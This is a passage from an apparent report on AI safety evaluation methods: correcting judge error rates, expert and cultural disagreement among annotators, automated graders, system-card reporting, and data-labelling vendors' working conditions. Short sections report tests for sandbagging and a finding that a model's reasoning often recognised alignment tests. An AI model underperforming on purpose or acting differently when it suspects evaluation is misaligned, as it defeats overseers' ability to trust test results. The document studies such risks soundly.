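Agreement doesn't show whether the judges are right, since two people can share a mistake. If a lab has a set of answers whose labels it trusts, it can measure a judge's errors directly. It can calculate the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of violations the judge catches, and specificity, which is the share of safe answers the judge passes.

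Suppose a model's true violation rate is 1%, and the judge catches 80% of violations (a sensitivity of 0.80) and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers (a specificity of 0.98). Among 10,000 answers, the judge flags 80 of the 100 violations and 198 of the 9,900 safe answers, or 278 in total. The measured violation rate is therefore about 2.8%, almost three times the true rate, and 71% of the flagged answers are safe.

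The same errors can make real progress look smaller. If the developer cuts the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, this judge will report 2.1%. Someone comparing 2.8% with 2.1% would think the model had improved by a quarter.

A correction published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 recovers the true rate when both error rates are known. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders, and the algebra is the same for human judges. The measured rate is the sum of violations caught and safe answers wrongly flagged:

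measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the numerator is 0.0278 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.0078 and the denominator is 0.80 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.78. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives 0.01, the true rate of 1%.

The lab only has estimates of the two error rates, and when violations are rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to specificity. If the lab in the example put specificity at 0.985 instead of 0.98, the formula would give a true rate of 1.6%, and at 0.975 it would give 0.4%. Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 safe answers with trusted labels, and few projects have that many. *DistressBench* used 75 conversations to calibrate its graders. In *On the limits and opportunities of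 AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, the grader got three of the 94 negative calibration items wrong. One more or one fewer mistake would have changed the estimated false alarm rate by about a third. The study included this uncertainty in its confidence intervals, as anyone using the correction should.

When the measured rate is lower than the estimated rate of false alarms, the formula gives a negative number, which researchers usually replace with zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator shrinks towards zero. The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the test as on the calibration set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that this assumption fails if the riskiest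 content is also the hardest to label. A calibration set of easy examples would then overstate the judge's accuracy.

When judges miss violations, the measured violation rate is too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a commercial AI agent whose automated judge caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. The judge flagged nothing in one batch of conversations, and no formula can recover the true rate from a count of zero. In Anthropic's election test, the upper limit of about 1% on the true violation rate assumes a perfect judge. If the judge caught only one violation in five, the limit would be about 5%.

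A rate corrected for the judge's errors works best alongside the raw one. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task. Its judge flags violations too often, so the paper reports the violations that software could verify, the total including the judge's flags, and a corrected estimate. It treats the corrected estimate as a secondary check because the error rates used to calculate it come from a small pilot audit. System cards would be easier to interpret if labs gave the same three figures.

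### How far clinicians agree

Mental health is a good test of expert judgement because labs now consult many clinicians about it and mistakes can cost lives. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 answers from difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. When several clinicians judged whether the same answer was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair.

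How good this level of agreement is depends on how many answers the clinicians rejected. At 74% agreement, the middle of the range, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.48 if each clinician rejected half the answers, but only 0.19 if each rejected a fifth. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either model's own rate. If clinicians made the same kinds of mistake about both models, random errors would shrink the measured improvement and could not have created it.

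*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest agreement. Three certified psychiatrists used five-point scales to rate 360 answers from four models on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. They first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising. Reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation (the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the answers), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicide, and least about answers on ADHD.

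Part of this may be because the answers were similar in quality, which lowers the correlation even if the judges' scores are close. The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently, with 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another. But neither problem explains the ratings on "boundaries", meaning how clearly the model explained its own limits. One psychiatrist gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while another gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. In interviews, the two described clear but different rules, which each had applied consistently. The stricter psychiatrist gave a high score only if the model reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one accepted any answer that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

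Agreement was much higher in *DistressBench*, on similar subject matter. Three clinicians judged whether replies in 75 conversations met specific criteria, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.64. They agreed least about whether a reply had recognised the user's distress (75.1% of the time). Rein and colleagues traced this to a gap in the instructions, which didn't specify whether the reply had to name the distress or could just show that it had understood. The clinicians also tried to label the safety of each turn in longer conversations, but they agreed too little for the researchers to use the labels.

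Clear criteria seem to help people without clinical training too. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging answers to users with symptoms of psychosis. The people who applied the criteria reached substantial agreement, although the paper lists using domain experts as raters as future work. Agreement is harder to reach on some qualities. Two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had a kappa of 0.80 on how much an answer soothed the user but only 0.40 on a measure called "endorse". They had only 60 rated answers in common, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

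These studies used different scales and statistics, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, experts agree more when they answer narrow questions than when they give an overall score. Rubrics increase agreement partly because their writers settle the controversial matters in advance. The clinicians in *DistressBench* judged whether a reply met a criterion, but the colleague who wrote the criterion had already decided that it was the right one. The psychiatrist who wanted an explicit reminder and the one who didn't could therefore apply each other's rubrics with near-perfect agreement and still disagree about what a good answer is.

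### Differences between groups and cultures

DICES, which Google researchers released in 2023, was an early attempt to study such differences on a large scale. It has two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. One contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. The other contains 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people in the United States, who came from a range of ages and ethnic groups. They answered yes, no or unsure to 16 questions about each conversation, on subjects such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. A yes to any question counted as an unsafe rating. After removing careless raters, Aroyo and colleagues found that just over 60% of ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

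The experts' label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert chose unsafe and the majority safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. More raters would hardly have changed this, because a majority among 104 people is already fairly stable. The disagreement is therefore between the public and the experts, who write the rating guidelines. It would be smaller in ordinary use, since the researchers picked conversations with a clear adversarial element and balanced the safe and unsafe ones.

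Agreement within ethnic groups depended on the statistic. Latine raters had the highest agreement on a chance-corrected measure, while White raters had the largest share of people choosing the most popular answer. A study that reported only one of these measures could mislead readers about which group agrees most. Aroyo and colleagues also found that some demographic traits mattered more than others. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier research found that people's moral values and rating habits predict their safety labels better than broad demographic categories do. Data on values is more expensive to collect, though, so projects often use demographics as a rough substitute.

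Pluralis found that agreement varied widely between countries. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in Taiwan, Pakistan and India. In Korea it was above 0.9 for prompts in English and about 0.5 for prompts in Korean. This gap may be due to the annotators rather than the language, because a vendor's annotators judged the English answers while research partners, most of them graduate students, judged the Korean ones. The highest figures are also somewhat suspect, because near-perfect agreement about cultural taste could mean that the items were easy or that annotators conferred.

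People from one culture can disagree just as sharply. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) had native Arabic speakers rate the cultural appropriateness of answers from 1 to 5. The 50 most disputed answers each received both a 1 and a 5, but they were selected for their disagreement, so they don't show how common such splits are. Agreement was moderate in *FanarGuard* (2025), a project on filtering Arabic models, with intraclass correlations of 0.63 to 0.66. Its researchers suspected that some annotators were uncomfortable with factual questions on sensitive topics, such as the regulation of LGBTQ+ matters in Western countries. If so, some low scores might reflect discomfort with the question rather than the quality of the answer.

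### Error to average away, or a choice between standards?

One view is that disagreement is mostly error, which a project should reduce and then average out. The lab pays annotators to apply its written harm policy, not to decide what that policy should be. Many disagreements do come from haste, fatigue or vague instructions, as shown by the careless raters in DICES and the gap in the *DistressBench* instructions. Better rules and training remove some of these disagreements, and combining several judges' ratings removes more.

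Combining judges' verdicts can greatly reduce errors. The judge in the earlier example catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. If three such judges make their mistakes independently, a majority vote catches about 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.12% of safe answers. With a true violation rate of 1%, the measured rate falls from 2.8% to about 1.0%. A single combined score is also more practical, because a lab has to either release a model or hold it back, and a threshold in a safety policy is useless if every score comes in several versions. A lab that could choose between standards after seeing the results might also choose the most flattering one.

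On the other view, some disagreement shows whose standard is being applied, and averaging loses that information. Majority voting worked in the calculation above only because the judges' mistakes were independent, but the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries was systematic. Averaging one's 4 and the other's 2 gives a 3, which reflects neither's view of the answer. One of the psychiatrists said "there's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical position, and the resulting agreement might be mere conformity.

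The case against majority voting is stronger still across borders. Carrying an e-cigarette is legal in many countries but illegal in Singapore, so an answer that helps someone pack one may be safe for one user and unsafe for another. A global majority vote would be wrong for one of them. Voting can also overrule a small group that recognises an insult most annotators miss. Labs can use split votes to identify subjects that need more cautious behaviour from the model or a human reviewer.

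Advocates of this second view have yet to show how much disagreement comes from sincere differences between raters. Aroyo and colleagues admit that they can't reliably separate such differences from rater error or poor task design. With only three psychiatrists, it is hard to tell a clinical philosophy from one person's scoring habits. The usual quality checks make this problem worse. A filter that removes anyone who gives nearly every item the same label would probably have removed the psychiatrist who gave 92% of answers a 2, even though that psychiatrist had a reason for doing so.

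A simple way to find out why judges disagree is to clarify the instructions and have the same people judge some of the answers again a few weeks later. Careless errors should change from one occasion to the next, and misunderstandings should disappear. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to reflect a real difference in standards. Each psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues rated each answer only once, so their data can't show which explanation is right, although judging by the interviews, differing standards are the more likely explanation for the boundaries scores.

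The first view is probably right for most test cases. Whether an answer contains working instructions for a weapon is a question of fact, and a lab should want its judges to agree on it. Where the policy leaves a question of values open, adding annotators won't settle it, so the lab has to choose a standard before it counts violations. That choice can matter more than any difference between models. If a score of 3 were the pass mark for boundaries, at least 92% of the 360 answers would fail by the strictest psychiatrist's standard, and almost none would fail by the most lenient one's.

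## Which judgements have automated graders taken over?

Labs and government institutes now use language models for much of the routine grading, because a large test produces more answers than a team of annotators could read. Simpler software is a poor substitute. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested a program that searched answers for telltale phrases. The program labelled fewer than 1% of the answers unsafe, missing most of the unsafe answers and most of the softly worded refusals. A language model does better because it can apply a rubric to an answer that contains none of the expected words.

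### Building and checking a grader

The lab builds a grader by writing instructions that contain the harm policy or rubric, adding the user's request and the model's answer, and asking for a label in a fixed format. Some graders must give more than a label. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the grader had to judge task success, policy compliance and risk separately, state its confidence and give a reason.

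People then label a sample of answers without seeing the grader's labels, and the grader labels the same sample. The lab compares the two sets by harm category, language and tested model, because the grader can do well overall and still fail in one category. If the lab rewrites the instructions to fix the mistakes, it needs a fresh sample, since the new version will look more accurate on the old one than it is. The grader should mark the remaining answers only after this check.

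Some automated graders fail when checked against human labels. The grader in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* matched the author's labels for task success on 36 of 54 items, the same number as a program that always gave the most common label would have matched. The paper advises against using that grader and treats the result as a reason to validate graders.

Better graders still make mistakes, and which kind they make matters more than how many. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a GPT-4o-mini grader's labels with human labels on 100 answers the grader had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe. The labels agreed on 93% of the answers, but 13 of the 14 errors were harmful answers that the grader had called safe. If 13% of the answers called safe were also harmful in a larger set where the grader flagged 10% as unsafe, the true violation rate would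 be about 22%. The 13% share may not carry over to other sets, because the sample deliberately included answers from models without safety training.

Published error rates can also mislead. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 answers, and the grader missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The paper gives a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but these are shares of all 270 answers. Its other figures imply that about 195 answers were harmful and 75 safe, so the grader missed about 13% of the harmful answers and flagged about 13% of the safe ones. The researchers conclude that their violation rates are too low, which is correct for a set of mostly harmful answers. But if only 1% of the answers were harmful, a grader with the same error rates would flag about 14% as harmful.

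Many researchers accept a grader if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two graders, one from Anthropic and one from Google, with three people on 80 samples. For ratings of the severity of harm in models' reasoning, the average correlation was 0.80 between graders and people and 0.74 among the people. Answers to adversarial prompts seem harder to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders' accuracy on them was often near chance, although its labellers saw only answers that another grader had already flagged.

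A grader may also favour models from its own developer, perhaps because it has learned to treat their style of answer as normal. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared graders from two developers on about 3,150 answers in ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 417 of them unsafe (13%), and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 478 unsafe (15%). This comparison can't reveal favouritism because all the answers came from a Llama model, which Meta makes. A proper test would have both graders label answers from both developers' models, then check those labels against human ones. If each grader missed more violations by its own developer's model than the other grader did, that would be good evidence of bias.

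### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models answer health questions. The project involved 262 physicians, but GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 judgements made by 186 of these physicians, covering 3,671 prompts and 34 criteria that recur across them. Usually two physicians judged each answer on a given criterion. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the grader.

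OpenAI also reported a macro F1 score of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as a grader, where 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a grader's "met" labels that are right) and recall (the share of met criteria that it finds). Macro F1 averages this figure with the equivalent one for "not met". Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would usually be right but would score only about 0.44.

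No grader could have scored perfectly, because the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. They did not differ much in general strictness, unlike the psychiatrists who applied different rules about boundaries. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Test designers could prevent some disagreements by adding the missing facts, but the gain would probably be small, since these gaps explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

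### Correcting the count with a human sample

A lab can correct a grader's count by having people label a random sample of the answers. Suppose a grader flags 300 of 10,000 answers, a rate of 3.0%. People then judge a random 500 of the 10,000. The grader flagged 15 of these, but people find only 9 violations, so the grader overcounts by 6 in 500, or 1.2 percentage points.

corrected rate = grader's rate on all answers − grader's overcount on the sample

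The corrected rate is 3.0% − 1.2% = 1.8%. This method doesn't require separate estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity, but the sample has to come from the same set of answers.

Most of the uncertainty now comes from the small human sample. With 10,000 answers, chance variation in the grader's rate is about 0.3 points either way. The estimated overcount is based on only six answers and has a margin of error of about 1 point. The 95% interval for the corrected rate therefore runs from roughly 0.8% to 2.8%. Grading another 10,000 answers automatically would hardly narrow that interval, but 2,000 human judgements would narrow it to about 0.6 points either way.

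The 500 human judgements alone would have given an estimate of 1.8%, with a margin of about 1.2 points, so the grader added little precision. It might even have reduced precision. The calculation above assumes that all six disagreements were false alarms, but eight false alarms and two missed violations would produce the same overcount with a margin of 1.3 points. A grader like this is still useful for finding answers that people should read.

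The lab could instead have people check all 300 flagged answers and only 200 of the 9,700 that the grader passed. Suppose they confirm 180 violations among the flagged answers and find none among the 200. The true rate is then at least 1.8%. Finding none in 200 is still compatible with violations in up to 1.5% of the answers the grader passed, so the true rate could be as high as 3.3%. Checking flagged answers quickly removes false alarms, but finding missed violations requires a large sample of the passed answers.

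### Who graded the results in system cards

When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests, as the company explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). To judge how far to trust such a claim, readers need to know who or what did the scoring, but system cards report this inconsistently.

Anthropic relies on automation for some of its most important results. Its automated behavioural audit puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios, and Anthropic describes it as its most comprehensive alignment test. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the new model had the best scores to date. A Claude model also graded Sonnet 5.5's answers to political requests. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card gives results on child safety, mental health and elections but doesn't name the grader.

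Some checks use both an automated grader and a person. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a check for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, looking for refusals, deliberate mistakes and half-hearted help. A researcher then followed up by hand on every transcript that scored above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. The researcher could not catch sandbagging in transcripts that Sonnet did not flag. One Claude model was also grading another, so a shared blind spot could have affected the result.

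OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responds safely to difficult requests based on real use. In describing these tests, OpenAI mentions graders but does not say whether they are people or models, or how often they make mistakes. It is equally vague about the scoring of long conversations in which an attacker adapts to the model's answers. Some of the requests came from human red teaming, but this doesn't show whether people also judged the answers.

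OpenAI also warns readers not to compare the scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its graders, policies and data change. For comparison, it lists older models' scores next to Astra's. Automated tests can also be misconfigured. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results for this reason.

A short note beside each result could fix most of this by listing the grader, the size of the human sample and the number of errors in each direction. Readers could then correct the result themselves.

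### What still needs people

A new harm policy has no labelled examples, so a lab has nothing to check a grader against. Annotators have to label the first batch, and their disagreements help the policy's writers find unclear wording. If the lab used a grader from the start, it would get a label for every answer, including those the policy doesn't clearly cover.

Contested cases need people for a similar reason. A grader's single label doesn't show that two physicians would have disagreed. Ideally, software would pick out such cases and send them to a panel, but Borgohain and Mariathas had little success at predicting them. Their best model, which used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion, ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Until someone finds a better method, labs will have to give a random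 sample of cases to several people to find out how often they disagree.

Expert probing is hard to automate because experts look for problems that are not in the rubric. A correct answer can also be misleading. In its playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI describes how Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting it know that high scores might lead the company to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly. When Apollo reviewed the model's reasoning, however, 52% of samples showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. The model might behave differently if it did not suspect a test. OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples for problems like this in every assessment.

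Automated graders cannot measure whether a model helps a novice carry out a physical task. Models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, but a novice also has to ask the right questions, choose the right materials and do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, and could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. All of them had ordinary internet access, and 77 also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

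The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit (P = 0.759). With only nine successes in total, it could not rule out a sizeable benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

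Other measures suggested a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without models. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in the group with models reached the step. In an analysis devised after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

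The participants' experience helps explain the gap between written tests and laboratory work. Models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in another task often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong, and novices were ill-equipped to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial shows that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. Measuring how much today's stronger models would help would require another laboratory trial with human participants.

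## Who are the annotators, and how do their conditions affect the results?

Labs still need some human annotators and hire many of them through vendors, whose choices about recruitment, pay and deadlines can change the labels used in a safety test.

### The vendors in late 2026

The largest vendors are private companies that publish little about their finances. The estimates below come from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors. The estimate for Mercor is later than the others, which come from *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (Asplund, 2026).

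| Vendor | Estimated revenue | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion, annualised | October 2026 |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion, annualised | Quoted in April 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | Quoted in April 2026 |
| Handshake | $1.1 billion, annualised | April 2026 |
| micro1 | $300 million, annualised | April 2026 |
| Turing | $300 million | 2024 |
| Invisible | $134 million | 2024 |

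Annualised revenue scales up a recent period to a full year, so it can be much higher than actual sales. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, although Sacra puts its annualised revenue at $2 billion by June. The figures for Mercor and Handshake also include the money they pass on to their workers. Without it, Handshake's $1.1 billion falls to about $450 million. None of the estimates separates safety testing from the sale of training data.

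Scale AI has the largest documented workforce. More than 900,000 freelancers work on its Outlier platform, according to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, though that figure doesn't measure how many are active in a given week. The company's revenue is uncertain. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* cites a Forbes projection that revenue would pass $1 billion in 2026, which is lower than the estimate in the table.

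Lists of Scale's customers also conflict. Asplund writes that OpenAI and Google cut ties after Meta bought nearly half of the company, but Reuters still names both as clients. *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), published in December by the Chinese financial news service 新浪财经, lists the accountancy firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of Defense as customers. Scale has cut dozens of jobs in the team that supplies data to leading labs, but told reporters that it was still investing in this business and reorganising to suit its customers' changing needs.

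Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match engineers abroad with technology companies. They switched to supplying professionals to produce training data after AI developers kept asking for them, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and AI model developers supplied about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information.

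About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. Two thirds of $614 million, spread over 26 weeks and 30,000 people, is roughly $525 per person per week. At $45 an hour, that would be about 12 hours of work a week. The workforce size and hourly rate are approximate, but the result suggests that Mercor is a part-time or irregular job for most of these people.

Handshake, which began as a job site for students and graduates, now recruits annotators from a network of 18 million students, doctorate holders and postdoctoral researchers. Two people told The Information that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training rose from between $5 million and $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year (*Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). Surge, Turing and Invisible also supply expert data to AI developers.

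Eight labs and large cloud companies account for most spending in this market, and Asplund considers the service standardised enough for these buyers to change vendors cheaply. A vendor that might lose a tenth of its revenue in a week has little power to refuse a shorter deadline, and can pass the pressure on to its workers.

Some labelling has also moved inside the labs. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta angered elite engineers by assigning them to label data.

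### The move to specialists

Much early annotation work consisted of simple tasks for very low pay. For *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), Posada, a Yale researcher, interviewed 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela. He told Democracy Now! in *Platform Extractivism* (2026) that some workers in Venezuela earned as little as 50 cents an hour at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic. One of them, a former computer science teacher, earned just over $2 on his first day of labelling images. His family made $20 on its best day. When that task disappeared, their earnings fell below one platform's payout minimum of $5 a week.

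Some annotation work still pays very little. In la diaria's *El costo oculto de la IA en Camerún* (2026), a student in Cameroon described earning less than a euro for four hours of labelling pedestrians, cars and road signs on Remotasks, a Scale AI platform. Those labels train driverless cars and image recognition systems, and have little to do with testing a chatbot's safety.

Demand for specialists grew as labs tried to make chatbots more reliable. Training on people's ratings had made the models sound clever, but their answers often weren't good enough to use. The models' programming was easier to improve because software can check whether code runs. No program can check a legal opinion or a financial analysis in the same way, so labs pay professionals to write detailed rubrics. A vendor that can produce rubrics for training can also produce them for safety tests.

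Scale AI's Outlier platform advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). The doctors' tasks include devising complex heart cases and ranking a model's answers. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* describes the Philippine and American jobs as the same work, although a cardiologist and a Tagalog speaker bring different skills. Scale says its rates reflect skills, location and project details, but the advertised rates don't show how much each contributes to the gap.

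A professional qualification raises an annotator's pay but adds little security. Outlier's terms let Scale withhold "some or all amounts accrued" if it decides a worker broke the rules, and let it close an account without notice for any reason. Posada found the same wording in the 2021 terms for Remotasks.

### How a vendor manages its workers

A writer using the pseudonym Katya for fear of retaliation told reporters about her time at Mercor, and 凤凰网 published a Chinese account. She answered an advertisement from Crossing Hurdles, which offered copywriting for $45 an hour or more. The link led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her about her CV some weeks later. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

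Several hundred people were already working on the project. They wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers referred only to "the client" and never told Katya whose model she was helping to train, or why. The project stopped two days after she began, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

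Her next job was closer to the judging in a safety test. She rated a chatbot's conversations with real users for tone and how well it followed instructions. The welcome call began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She was afraid that this project would vanish too, so she worked until she could no longer stay awake.

Vendors often screen candidates with automated interviews. The software scores filler words, pace and phrasing as well as the content of a candidate's answers, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of candidates, but a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the interview selects for careful judgement. If the score depends heavily on fluent speech, the interview may also exclude good annotators who are working in their second language.

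Another worker in bianet's report, who called herself Victoria, joined a project for a leading lab. Soon afterwards the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and the vendor withheld pay for work that ran over. The number of people on the project tripled, so workers also had to compete for tasks. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform Outlier for two years with the Paris research group DiPLab, told Reuters that it offered workers rewards of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours.

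Several companies can stand between an annotator and a lab. Katya worked through at least two, the recruiter and Mercor. On other projects, an outsourcing firm or a vendor's subsidiary employs or manages the workers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes accusations of underpayment and wage theft against these intermediaries and argues that large technology companies benefit from the arrangement.

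Hiding the customer's name can improve a safety test, because annotators who don't know which company made a model are less likely to favour or punish it. Hiding the model's purpose is more harmful, because an annotator who doesn't know whether an answer came from a children's product or a tool for virologists will struggle to apply a harm policy sensibly. Long chains of companies also make it harder for annotators to ask the person who wrote an unclear rule what it means.

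### Monitoring, pay disputes and lawsuits

In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, and that some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that it could turn this data into a video of a whole work session. Workers also have to send identity documents and video of their faces to a verification company, sometimes repeatedly and, noyb says, without explanation.

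Scale called these claims "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters (*Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*). It said it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect customers' secrets and pay people correctly. On certain projects, a separate tool records time and screen activity, and workers must agree to it and switch it on themselves. Outlier's August 2026 terms for screen monitoring provide for about one screenshot a minute and sometimes video, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026). Regulators have not yet decided whether the trackers in noyb's complaints are lawful.

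Scale, one of its subsidiaries, another company called HireArt and several managers have agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California. They deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. Up to about $4.2 million of the settlement would go to lawyers, leaving roughly $8.3 million before other costs. The judge had given preliminary approval but had not issued a final ruling by 17 November 2026.

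A lawsuit in Texas accuses Mercor of wrongly classifying lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors while it set their pay, controlled their hours and watched their screens. Mercor asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) describes similar allegations on behalf of thousands of college students. If courts decide that these workers are employees, vendors will probably find it harder to end projects overnight or leave waiting time unpaid.

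Workers also describe sudden losses of income. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who work on these platforms, and nearly all said that demands had grown while pay and time per task had fallen. A designer who labelled videos for Meta earned $21 an hour until her project ended. Infobae reports that the same work reappeared days later under another name at $16 an hour. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that contractors accused Mercor of dismissing them and then offering them different work at a much lower rate.

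Remotasks left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Scale said it had given workers three weeks' notice, but later admitted that Kenyan workers never received it because of "operational errors". At a meeting that year, AI companies and outsourcing firms agreed that pay should improve. Cook notes that no workers were present for the discussion of their representation.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, describes American data workers' complaints, including unpaid training, unclear performance measures and a lack of mental health protection. Mental health matters particularly in safety work because annotators have to read or write about abuse, suicide and violence. Gillespie and colleagues want researchers to study how this work affects red teamers and to learn from the experience of content moderators. One form of support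 is to let annotators decline distressing subjects, as Anthropic did in its 2022 experiment, but a vendor that does this needs enough willing annotators for every subject.

### How working conditions change a safety score

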